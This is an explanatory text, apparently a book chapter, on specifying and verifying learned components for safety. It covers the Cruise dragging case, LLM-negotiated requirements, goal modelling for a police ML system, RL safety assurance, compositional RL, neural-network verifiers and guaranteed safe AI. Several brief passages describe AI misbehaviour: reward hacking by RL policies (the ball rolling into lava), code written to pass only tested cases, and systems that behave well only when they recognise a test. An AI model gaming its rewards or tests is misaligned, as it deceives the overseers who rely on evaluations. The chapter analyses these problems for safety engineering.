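Clearing the lane and waiting for confirmation both aim at safety, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The two goals conflict under the boundary condition that a collision stops the car in a lane and nobody confirms within time *d* that it can move. Cruise's design in effect prioritized clearing the lane. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian could have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting would also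 leave more lanes blocked after minor bumps.

One could instead treat the accident as an obstacle to the single goal that the car never moves with a person underneath. The software had lost track of the woman after the first vehicle hit her, and when the taxi began to reposition itself, it no longer took into account that the taxi had just run over a presumed pedestrian. Better tracking might have prevented the dragging. But the obstacle view leads to a rule such as "stay put if somebody is under the car", which this taxi could not have followed because it did not detect her. A rule that applies after any collision depends only on detecting the impact, so it would have protected her even with such poor tracking.

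### Letting language models negotiate

Engineers often write goals in ordinary language, which a satisfiability checker cannot process. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find and resolve conflicts between such goals. It instructs five copies of one model to each prioritise a different quality: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness or responsibility. Each copy writes requirements from a short project description. A coordinator then flags pairs of requirements with similar wording, and the model classifies each pair as redundant, competing for a resource or logically incompatible. The copies propose and criticise compromises for up to three rounds, and the program assembles the results into a KAOS goal model.

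In the main example, the safety copy requires a self-driving car to combine its sensor data within 500 ms, which leaves time for a second channel to verify it. The efficiency copy sets the limit at 30 ms. As written, the two requirements don't conflict, because a system that takes 30 ms meets both. The conflict depends on an unstated assumption that verification takes longer than 30 ms.

After three rounds the copies agree on a fast path that finishes within 30 ms in at least 99% of cases, and a thorough check of up to 500 ms that runs separately when something looks wrong. Planning continues on the fast path's data in the meantime. Cheng and colleagues say this sacrifices neither safety nor efficiency. The compromise may be sensible, but it weakens the safety goal, because a car at 50 km/h could travel 6.9 m in those 500 ms on data that already looked wrong.

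The evaluation compares QUARE with two earlier frameworks, MARE and iReDev, on five project descriptions of 58 to 323 words:

| Measure | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements per project | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Conflicts resolved | 66.7% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Clauses of safety or security standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
| Feasibility, scored 1 to 5 by a language model | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.96 |
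| Feasibility, scored 1 to 5 by people | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.30 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute QUARE's low resolution rate to better detection, since it finds 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. On those averages, if MARE found 10 conflicts and resolved about 7, QUARE would find 32 and resolve 8. The other 24 would go to a later step that settles them by priority weights and keeps a record for human review. By default, all goals have equal weight, including safety and saving energy.

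QUARE's coverage of standards is also less impressive than it looks, because QUARE is the only one of the three frameworks that looks up the relevant clauses, and the language model that did the marking counted partly satisfied clauses as covered. Two people checked 74 requirements and also ranked QUARE first on all five criteria, but their margins on feasibility and verifiability were much smaller than the language model's.

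QUARE's evaluation had no list of known conflicts to compare with, so it did not test whether QUARE finds the conflicts that matter. The coordinator's first filter passes on only pairs with similar wording, so it could drop a pair such as "stay put after a collision" and "leave the lane promptly". The check of the finished goal model covers its links and looks for contradictions, but not for boundary conditions. It found no contradictions in any framework's output. All the runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so stronger models might negotiate better. No stakeholders took part, so the evaluation can't show whether the people affected would accept the compromises. A harder test would describe the mine pump in ordinary language, without mentioning that methane and high water can coincide, and see whether any of the five copies raised that possibility.

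## Giving a subgoal to a learned component

Once the engineers have dealt with the obstacles and conflicts they know about, they assign each leaf goal to a component. A programmer can write the braking controller directly from its leaf goal, but for the learned detector, a team has to turn the leaf goal into labels, a dataset and a training objective, and its meaning can change at each step.

### From a leaf goal to a test

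For the detector, the steps might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Example | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in words | Report a pedestrian in the path within 0.2 s, and keep reporting | Engineers may disagree about who counts as a pedestrian |
| Measurable property | The share of labelled pedestrians that the detector reports | Labellers overlook people, and the share ignores the 0.2 s |
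| Threshold | At least 95% | An average can hide a group that the detector misses |
| Data requirement | 50,000 images from the city's streets, in all seasons | Nobody thinks to ask for wheelchair users |
| Training objective | The smallest weighted sum of errors on those images | The sum doesn't contain the 95% |
| Test | 5,000 images kept out of training | They can have the same gaps as the training images |

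The requirement is a condition on what the detector does in the car. The metric is a number calculated from a sample to judge whether the requirement holds. Training adjusts the component to improve another number, the training objective, which is called a loss for a detector and a reward for a reinforcement-learning policy. A team can improve the objective without improving the metric, and can improve the metric without getting closer to the requirement.

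Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of the images that show one. If the misses are scattered, it will probably report the same person in the next image. If they all involve people pushing prams, it may never report those people. The metric is 99% in both cases, but the car is likely to hit somebody only in the second.

Thresholds on averages have a similar weakness. If 5% of pedestrians are children, a detector that finds 99% of adults and half the children still finds 96.6% of pedestrians and passes a 95% threshold. A separate threshold for children would catch this, but the team can only set one for a group somebody has thought of.

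Engineers can treat the data requirement as a goal and refine it like any other. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ready-made goal model for this purpose. The model covers the quantity, quality, management and ethics of data, and attaches measurable indicators to some of its goals. Its quality goals include data that are representative of the situation in which the component will work and data that are balanced between categories. These two goals can conflict. If 5% of the pedestrians in a city are children, a representative dataset of pedestrians has 5% children, while one balanced between children and adults has 50%. A team might train on the balanced set and test on the representative one, but it would then need two data requirements.

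### The law-enforcement study

Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a real system in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*. They used KAOS to design software that helps a UK law enforcement agency decide which suspects to look at first in cases of online sexual offences against children. The software processes text such as chat logs and forum posts.

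Interviews with eleven investigators produced 557 distinct goals. The team classed 203 of them as environment assumptions and selected 30 leaf goals as software requirements for a prototype. Of these, 15 went to learned models, 13 to ordinary software and 2 to investigators.

In classical KAOS, engineers decide whether a component can take a goal by asking what it can observe and control. What a learned model can observe is harder to determine. The model receives every word of a chat log, but Alrajeh and colleagues could train it to recognise a feature only if experts had labelled examples of that feature. They therefore inferred what each model could observe from the labels and the kind of input available. They still could not be sure whether the text reveals the feature at all, or whether the model can learn to recognise it reliably.

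Psychologists and linguists on the team marked nearly 89,000 passages using 636 behavioural labels. Only 106 of those labels corresponded to anything in the goal model, and some concepts in the goal model had no label. For these concepts, the team added labels, asked for more data or changed the goals. Some goals were too vague to label. For example, different investigators meant different things by "high harm".

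Each assignment was provisional. The team gave a goal to a model if the text seemed to contain enough evidence and labelled examples existed, then trained the model and looked at the results. If the results were poor, the team could relabel the data, try another type of model, or give the goal to ordinary software or a person. From the start, the team gave investigators or ordinary software any goal that depended on information missing from the text or on a legal threshold.

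A conventional software operation has postconditions, which state what must be true when it finishes. A model that returns a probability can't guarantee a correct answer, so the team replaced postconditions with thresholds on test results, such as precision of at least 0.75 and recall of at least 0.85. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain the feature, and recall is the share of passages with the feature that the model flags. The team prioritized recall because it considered a missed suspect worse than a false lead.

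It tried two types of model. One was BERT, a language model from 2018, which the team trained further on the labelled passages. The other was a logic learner, which looks for rules that fit the examples and can use background knowledge about how concepts relate. The results for three features were:

| Labelled examples | BERT: precision / recall / F1 | Logic learner: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
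| 957 | 0.92 / 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.76 |
| 664 | 0.80 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.70 / 0.69 |
| 72 | 0.62 / 1.00 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.91 |

F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. BERT did better on the two features with hundreds of examples, and the logic learner did better on the feature with 72. If the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 applied to all three features, BERT would meet them on the first and the logic learner on the third. Neither would meet them on the second, so that goal would need more data, a lower threshold or a person to carry it out.

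The comparison is suggestive, but each row concerns a different feature, and the third feature may be better suited to rules. The perfect recall is also based on few examples. If the team had kept a fifth of the 72 for testing, a recall of 1.00 would mean 14 out of 14, and a model with a true recall of 81% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

A precision threshold also contains an assumption about how common the feature is. Suppose that half the test passages contain the feature and that a model only just meets both thresholds. The model then wrongly flags about 28% of the passages without the feature. If only 1 in 100 passages in everyday casework contains the feature, the same model's precision falls from 75% to about 3%, which gives investigators about 33 false leads for every real one. The threshold therefore means little unless the goal model also states how common the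 feature is expected to be.

The design treats every prediction as advice that an investigator has to check before anyone acts. This check is an expectation on people, and a long run of false leads, or of correct ones, could make investigators less careful, just as the operator at Tempe became less attentive.

The study is one team's account of one project, and no second team built the same system without KAOS, so it can't show that goal modelling made the software better. Alrajeh and colleagues warn against assuming that the findings apply to other crimes or agencies. The study does give a concrete reason to collect data while refining goals instead of afterwards, because the labels determined which goals a model could be given.

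### A delivery vehicle and its reward

A reinforcement-learning policy produces its own data as it acts, so developers cannot specify a dataset in advance, as they can for a model that labels text. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, the safety process for machine learning, to such policies. The adapted process, AMLAS-RL, has six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the developers produce evidence for a safety case, and they return to an earlier stage if a requirement is not met.

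The running example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach a destination before it runs out of energy, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in several unsafe zones. Scoping gives three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: the vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
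- SR3: the probability of hitting the obstacle is at most 0.1.

In the requirements stage, engineers normally translate requirements on the system into requirements on the learned component. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so Imrie and colleagues pass the three system requirements on unchanged. But the policy's only input is 48 readings of the distance to the destination, the zones and the obstacle. It can't observe how much energy is left or how long it has already spent in unsafe zones, although SR1 and SR2 depend on these. By the classical test of realizability, an engineer would add both as inputs. Without them, the policy can still meet the limits by being quick and careful in general, but it can't use the fact that it has reached step 19 to decide to leave a zone.

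In the data stage, the developers write a training plan and a test plan, and a separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers can't see. Training places all the objects at random in each episode. The developers then choose the reward. The policy gains reward for getting closer to the destination, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision.

This reward includes none of the three limits. The 21st step in an unsafe zone carries the same penalty as the first, although only the 21st breaks SR2. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in unsafe zones, a ratio that appears in none of the requirements. The reward is a way to get the policy to behave roughly as required, and only tests can show whether it worked.

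| | Developers' test (1,000 trials) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements from random starts. The verification team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 more trials, ran a model checker on it, and got similar results. But in trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, the vehicle fell short of SR1 and SR2. Imrie and colleagues therefore sent it back to the data stage, so it never reached deployment.

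The passes are weaker evidence than they seem. SR2 limits the steps spent in unsafe zones on every mission, but the reported result is an average. If three quarters of the missions avoided the unsafe zones and the rest spent 62 steps in them, the average would be 15.5, yet a quarter of the missions would break the requirement. The 60.2% for SR1 is so close to the limit that chance could explain the pass, since 1,000 trials leave a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. The failure at 57.6% could also be due to chance, because 250 trials leave a margin of about 6 points.

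SR1 also doesn't specify which missions the 60% covers. The vehicle probably passes over random starts but may not over starts near the obstacle, so the random placement of objects is an environment assumption. In a depot with a pillar beside the loading bay, every mission would start near an obstacle, and the figure from random starts would be weak evidence of how the vehicle performs there.

Mistakes can also enter when people write requirements as formulas. The vehicle's model uses code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the destination, but the published formulas swap them. As published, the formulas require the vehicle to hit the obstacle on at least 60% of missions and to arrive on at most 10%. The published reward also has a sign error: it subtracts a negative cost, which rewards collisions. The results suggest the team ran the right versions, but a model checker would have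 accepted either version.

Imrie and colleagues also consider a policy that always drives in reverse. They treat this as possible reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through behaviour nobody wanted. But a vehicle could satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3 in reverse. If reversing endangers the goods, the goal model is missing a requirement, and a better reward for the existing requirements would not fix that.

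### Splitting the task of a single policy

A single policy controls the delivery vehicle for the whole mission. If it fails, the overall success rate gives little idea of which part of the mission went wrong. Engineers can't find a part of the network that handles steering round obstacles, but they can split the mission into phases and test the policy on each one.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, do this for a simulated delivery drone. They train one policy on the whole flight for 20 million steps, then evaluate it on three subtasks: take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and descent and landing. As in ordinary STPA, they first name the hazards, such as coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle.

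For each subtask they list unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in some context. STPA has standard prompts for finding them. For obstacle avoidance, the prompts suggest that the drone might not swerve when it should, swerve when nothing is there, swerve too late, or swerve too little. To find out when these happen, they put a tree between the drone and its target and fly 20 runs at each of several wind speeds:

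| Wind | Runs in which the drone got past the tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90% of runs. The recorded flights suggest that the failures came mainly from swerves of the wrong size. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) among obstacles like those in training.

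The test result has become an environment assumption. The goal "the drone avoids obstacles" now holds, at best, only while the wind stays below 4.5 m/s, and somebody has to be responsible for that assumption. The drone's listed equipment includes a lidar, GPS and motion sensors, but nothing that measures wind. An operator would have to check the wind before launch and rely on it staying below the limit during the flight.

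The operating limit is also doubtful. At 4.5 m/s the drone failed once in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate between 0.1% and 25%. In calm air it got past the tree every time but still broke the minimum separation of 0.25 m, the requirement that the analysis started from. The limit therefore protects the success rate but doesn't ensure that the drone meets this requirement. Senczyszyn and colleagues respond by adding training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but they leave the results of this retraining to later work.

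Passing the tests for each phase separately doesn't guarantee that the whole mission will succeed either. The obstacle tests start the drone at a fixed distance from the tree. In a real flight, the drone might pass the last tree fast and tilted, then begin its descent from a state that no landing test covered. Before engineers can infer mission success from the phase tests, they have to specify the states in which each phase may begin and end.

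### Separately trained policies

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, make those handovers explicit, building on a framework from *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021). They divide a task among several policies and train each one separately. A subtask has four parts:

- entry conditions, the states in which its policy may start;
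- exit conditions, the states it must reach;
- a time limit;
- a required probability of reaching an exit condition in time, from every entry condition.

Each policy must be able to start wherever the previous one finishes. The paper's main example is a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava, and touching the lava ends the attempt. Each policy crosses one room, and a planner chooses the route. The task is to get from one corner to another with a probability of at least 0.95.

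They prove that if every policy meets its required probability, the whole system succeeds at least as often as the planner predicts. This theorem is the probabilistic counterpart of the completeness test for ordinary subgoals. It also lets a program work backwards from the 0.95 to find the lowest success rate required in each room.

The program first chose the shortest route, which went through the lava rooms. The policy for the first of these rooms needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after using up its training budget, because each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The program then switched to a longer route without lava, whose five policies each needed 0.99, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. It trained these policies, and the system met the overall requirement. In a goal model, the two routes would be an OR-refinement. Here a program switches between them, whereas the police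 project reassigned goals by hand when a model did badly.

The separate policies also learned faster, taking fewer than two million training steps in total, compared with about thirty million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't fair, because someone had already specified for their system where each subtask begins and ends.

The requirement and the reward remain separate here too. In the simplest version, a policy earns 1 for reaching an exit and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the probability of success. In a version where the policy rolls a ball, that reward came too rarely for training to work well, so Neary and colleagues added a penalty at every step that grew with the distance from the exit. The policy could then score well by rolling into the lava at once to stop the penalties, so they had to add another penalty for touching lava.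 None of these changes affected the required success rates.

The theorem requires a success rate that holds from every entry condition, but the experiments estimate it from 300 runs with random starts. A policy that always succeeds from nine of its ten entry points and never from the tenth will have an estimated success rate of about 90%. If the previous policy always finishes at the tenth, the system always fails. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, but found that the predictions closely matched the observed success rates in the labyrinth.

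The number of runs also matters. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the framework to a Warthog ground robot, again with an overall requirement of 0.95, and estimates each policy's success rate from 100 simulated runs. Even if all 100 runs succeed, they only support a success rate of at least about 0.97 at the usual 95% confidence level, so two such policies in sequence could fall below 0.95.

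Dividing the task also helps when the environment changes. *VeRecycle* (2025) considers systems in which each policy has a certificate, a mathematical guarantee of a minimum success rate. If the dynamics change in one part of the environment, say because the floor of one room becomes slippery, the method calculates what each policy can still guarantee, then combines the results along a route. Engineers can keep the guarantees for the unaffected rooms and reconsider only the rest, which they could not do with a single policy for the whole task.

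Sometimes a subtask is badly specified. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that revises a subtask when its policy misses a required success rate. It can shrink the target area to exclude a dead end, add an intermediate goal, restrict where the policy starts, or find a detour. Any run that satisfies the new specification provably satisfies the old one too. On a task with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost zero to about 60%, still far below the 99% target.

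In one test, restricting the starting points raised the policy's success rate from 40% to 80% by excluding those from which it could not reach the goal. This is a real improvement if an earlier policy can bring the system to the remaining points. But if the system starts wherever it happens to be, the restriction only strengthens an assumption, and runs from the excluded points still fail.

AutoSpec also needs successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning method that spread its effort across all the subtasks at once, some subtasks never succeeded, so AutoSpec could not redraw them. A person therefore still has to divide any subtask that is far too hard.

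Developers can use subtasks in training even when a single model does all the work. Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, argue that when a language-model agent gets one reward for a whole multi-step task, the reward doesn't show which skill caused a failure. They divide the reward among a fixed list of subtasks and give most of the credit or blame for each subtask to the steps that mattered for it. This directs training towards the weak skill, but it doesn't set a required success rate for any subtask, so developers still have to write those requirements and test them separately.

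## Why a learned component can rarely be proved to meet its subgoal

Neary and colleagues proved that a chain of policies succeeds if each policy reaches its required success rate, but they could only estimate those rates from test runs. For the braking controller, by contrast, engineers can write the leaf goal as a formula and use software to check that the program satisfies it in every possible run.

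Four problems make it hard to prove that the detector meets its subgoal. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. Checking a large network can take too long to be practical. The properties researchers prove about image networks differ from the detector's subgoal. A proof about how the car affects people holds only in a model of the street. Better tools can greatly reduce the computing time but can do much less about the other three problems.

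### No exact definition of a pedestrian

To prove that the detector meets its leaf goal, the team would need an exact rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and the detector's specification doesn't contain one. But such a rule would itself be a perfect detector, and the team could install it in the car instead of the network.

Labelled images don't provide such a rule, because each label gives the right answer for only one image, so proving that the detector is right about 5,000 labelled images is equivalent to testing it on 5,000 cases.

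The same problem arises with text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so an exact definition would need a detailed model of the world, and people also disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could forbid something easier to measure, such as recommending more than the maximum dose of a drug. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes can become poor measures of harm once a system optimises for them.

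The top of the goal tree is easier to formalise. "The car hits no pedestrian" concerns bodies and distances, so engineers can define a collision without mentioning pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend stating safety for the whole system when a single component's task is too hard to define. But to prove that the system meets the top goal, engineers need a model of how people on the street produce images in the camera.

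No calculation can settle what a word like "pedestrian" ought to cover. But better tools could collect borderline cases, such as a person on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window, for people to judge.

### Too many cases to check

Suppose engineers do have an exact property, for example that a network's output stays below 1.5 whenever its inputs lie within given ranges. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property or find an input that violates it.

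Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1. One unit computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. A simple verifier could proceed like this:

1. It bounds each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1.
2. It adds the bounds. The output lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the limit of 1.5.
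3. It splits the problem. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and the output is again at most 1.
4. The limit holds in both cases, so the verifier has proved it for every *x*.

Modern verifiers calculate much tighter bounds and process many cases at once on graphics chips, but the best ones still alternate between bounding and splitting. Every unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

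*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. The problem is hard because a network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1, so the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The sum of such units counts the failed clauses, and a few more units can rule out values between 0 and 1. Proving that the count never reaches 0 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that is fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

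The theorem concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed under time limits. One benchmark consisted of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all. The table gives the best single-verifier result on some other benchmarks. "True" means that the verifier proved the property, and "false" means that it found a counterexample.

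| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Rules covering ranges of inputs | 186 of 186 (139 true, 47 false) |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Conditions on every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 (6 true, 6 false) |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image don't change its class | 160 of 200 (127 true, 33 false) |
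| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | The same | 36 of 45 (all false) |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, from one changed pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 (all true) |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026.

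The 94% does not apply to networks in general, because the benchmark designers chose problems that were neither trivial nor too hard to solve. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a huge network can be easy to check if only one pixel may change. For one benchmark, the designers shrank two vision transformers to fewer than 80,000 parameters because larger ones would have been too difficult. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters.

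Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network, which sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, classifies 57% of them correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% of the photographs keep their correct class when every pixel value changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. With a limit of 2 steps, a similar network classifies 84% correctly, and the proof succeeds for 66%.

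Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winning verifier and 94 from the one in fourth place. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a chip that rounds its results, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could fail on the chip.

Better tools help more with this difficulty than with the other three. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The NP-completeness theorem still makes it very unlikely that any verifier will be fast on every network.

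### True properties that are not the goal

Researchers who verify image networks most often prove local robustness. They take one image and a small number ε, and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε.

Suppose a verifier has proved this for the braking detector on 5,000 images, with ε equal to 2 steps of brightness out of 255. One of the images shows a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 40) crossing in front of a pale wall (brightness 200), 20.7 m from the camera. If she walks at 1.4 m/s, she moves 14 cm in the next 0.1 s, or about 7 pixels by the rule used earlier for a pedestrian's height. Pixels along the edges of her coat change by 160 steps, which is 80 times ε, so the proof for the first image doesn't cover an image taken a tenth of a second later.

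Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. Suppose the detector misses a child one metre tall at the same distance. A verifier may be able to prove that it still misses her under every pixel change within ε. The detector would then satisfy the robustness property even though the car hits the child.

Researchers have tried to verify properties closer to real conditions. In the MetaRoom competition benchmark, the camera moves while the network recognises an object in a room. The best verifiers proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are as small as 0.01 mm in either direction, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. Engineers would need 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of driving in an unchanging scene.

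Another benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, the same family of detectors that the braking car uses. The verifier has to prove that the network still finds an object after small changes to the image. The images are 52 pixels high, too small to fit a pedestrian at the 60-pixel height assumed earlier for reliable detection.

For text, researchers have to invent a substitute for small changes. For the safeNLP benchmark, they reworded sentences, including questions to a medical chatbot, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the versions of each sentence. The property to prove is that a network classifies every point in a box the same way. The two best verifiers decided all 1,080 cases and found the property false in 662. But a box can contain points that match no sentence, and it can leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so proving the property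 true or false doesn't establish how the network treats everything a patient might type.

More expressive tools can narrow this gap, but they can't close it for the detector, because a property equivalent to its leaf goal would have to include the undefined phrase "shows a pedestrian". The gap is much smaller for ACAS Xu because its inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can write a rule such as "if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, do not advise staying on course" directly in terms of those inputs.

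### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof that the car hits nobody also needs a description of how the world responds, which is D in Jackson and Zave's formula.

In one competition benchmark, a small network controls a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The best verifiers proved 68 of 80 stability properties and found counterexamples to the rest. To keep the calculation manageable, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to a drone that flies exactly as this second network predicts.

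Some researchers use a learned model in place of a camera. In one benchmark, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network has to estimate that distance from the picture. "A picture of a vehicle 20 m away" then means exactly what the generator draws for 20 m, but real cameras may produce pictures that the generator never does. The best verifiers proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12.

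Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in a model weaken a safety proof. If a system is proved safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. The guaranteed probability of safety over that hour is 96% if ε is one in a million, but only 70% if ε is one in 100,000. The real risk may be much smaller, because many errors do no harm.

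The value of ε has to come from measurements. Better tools can compare the model's predictions with what happens and show where they differ. But a proof can't establish that the model is right, because the model is one of the proof's premises.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want developers of high-risk AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

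- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Their "safety specification" corresponds to R, not S, in the formula D, S ⊨ R. The world model corresponds to D, and S describes the AI system.

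The approach varies in strength. The world model can range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a model verified against the laws of physics, and verification can range from informal tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three of their eleven levels of verification as strong guarantees.

They argue that tests alone can't provide such guarantees. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A system might also behave well only in situations it can identify as tests.

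They also answer several objections, including that the world is too complicated to model accurately. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that somebody has thought to include. A model that assumes the car brakes at 5 to 8 m/s² is safer to rely on than one that assumes exactly 7, but if rain reduces the figure to 4, both are wrong.

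They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because a plan needs good predictions about only one course of events, while a guarantee has to cover every one that could do harm. Predictions made inside a neural network are also not a model that people can audit.

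Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Like a goal model, however, a world model helps only with the assumptions somebody has written down.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and proving safety for all of them. For the braking car, the set can't include everything a pedestrian could physically do, so the engineers still have to rely on the expectation that pedestrians step out at least 20.7 m ahead.

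Specifications are hard to write, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. They expect AI systems to help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. That would speed up the search for mistakes, though people would still have to judge which candidate was right.

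The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. Its original plan included building a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its behaviour. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has cancelled its plans to train specialised AI and moved the £18 million for that work into general tools for modelling and proof.

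The first applications are now in cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations and other infrastructure. HACMS, a US military research programme, set a precedent. According to Ammann, its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A firewall is also much easier to prove correct than a pedestrian detector, because engineers can define exactly which messages it should block.

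### When AI systems write the proofs

Proofs about software used to take too much expert labour for most projects. AI systems are starting to change this. Ammann cites research from 2025 on AI that writes formal proofs at the level of a mathematical Olympiad. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote such a proof, because a small program called a proof kernel can check every step. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker takes a few hundred lines of code.

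A kernel is also harder to fool than a set of tests. An AI system rewarded for passing tests can write code that handles only the tested cases. As Dalrymple says in ARIA's interview, a proof has to cover all cases.

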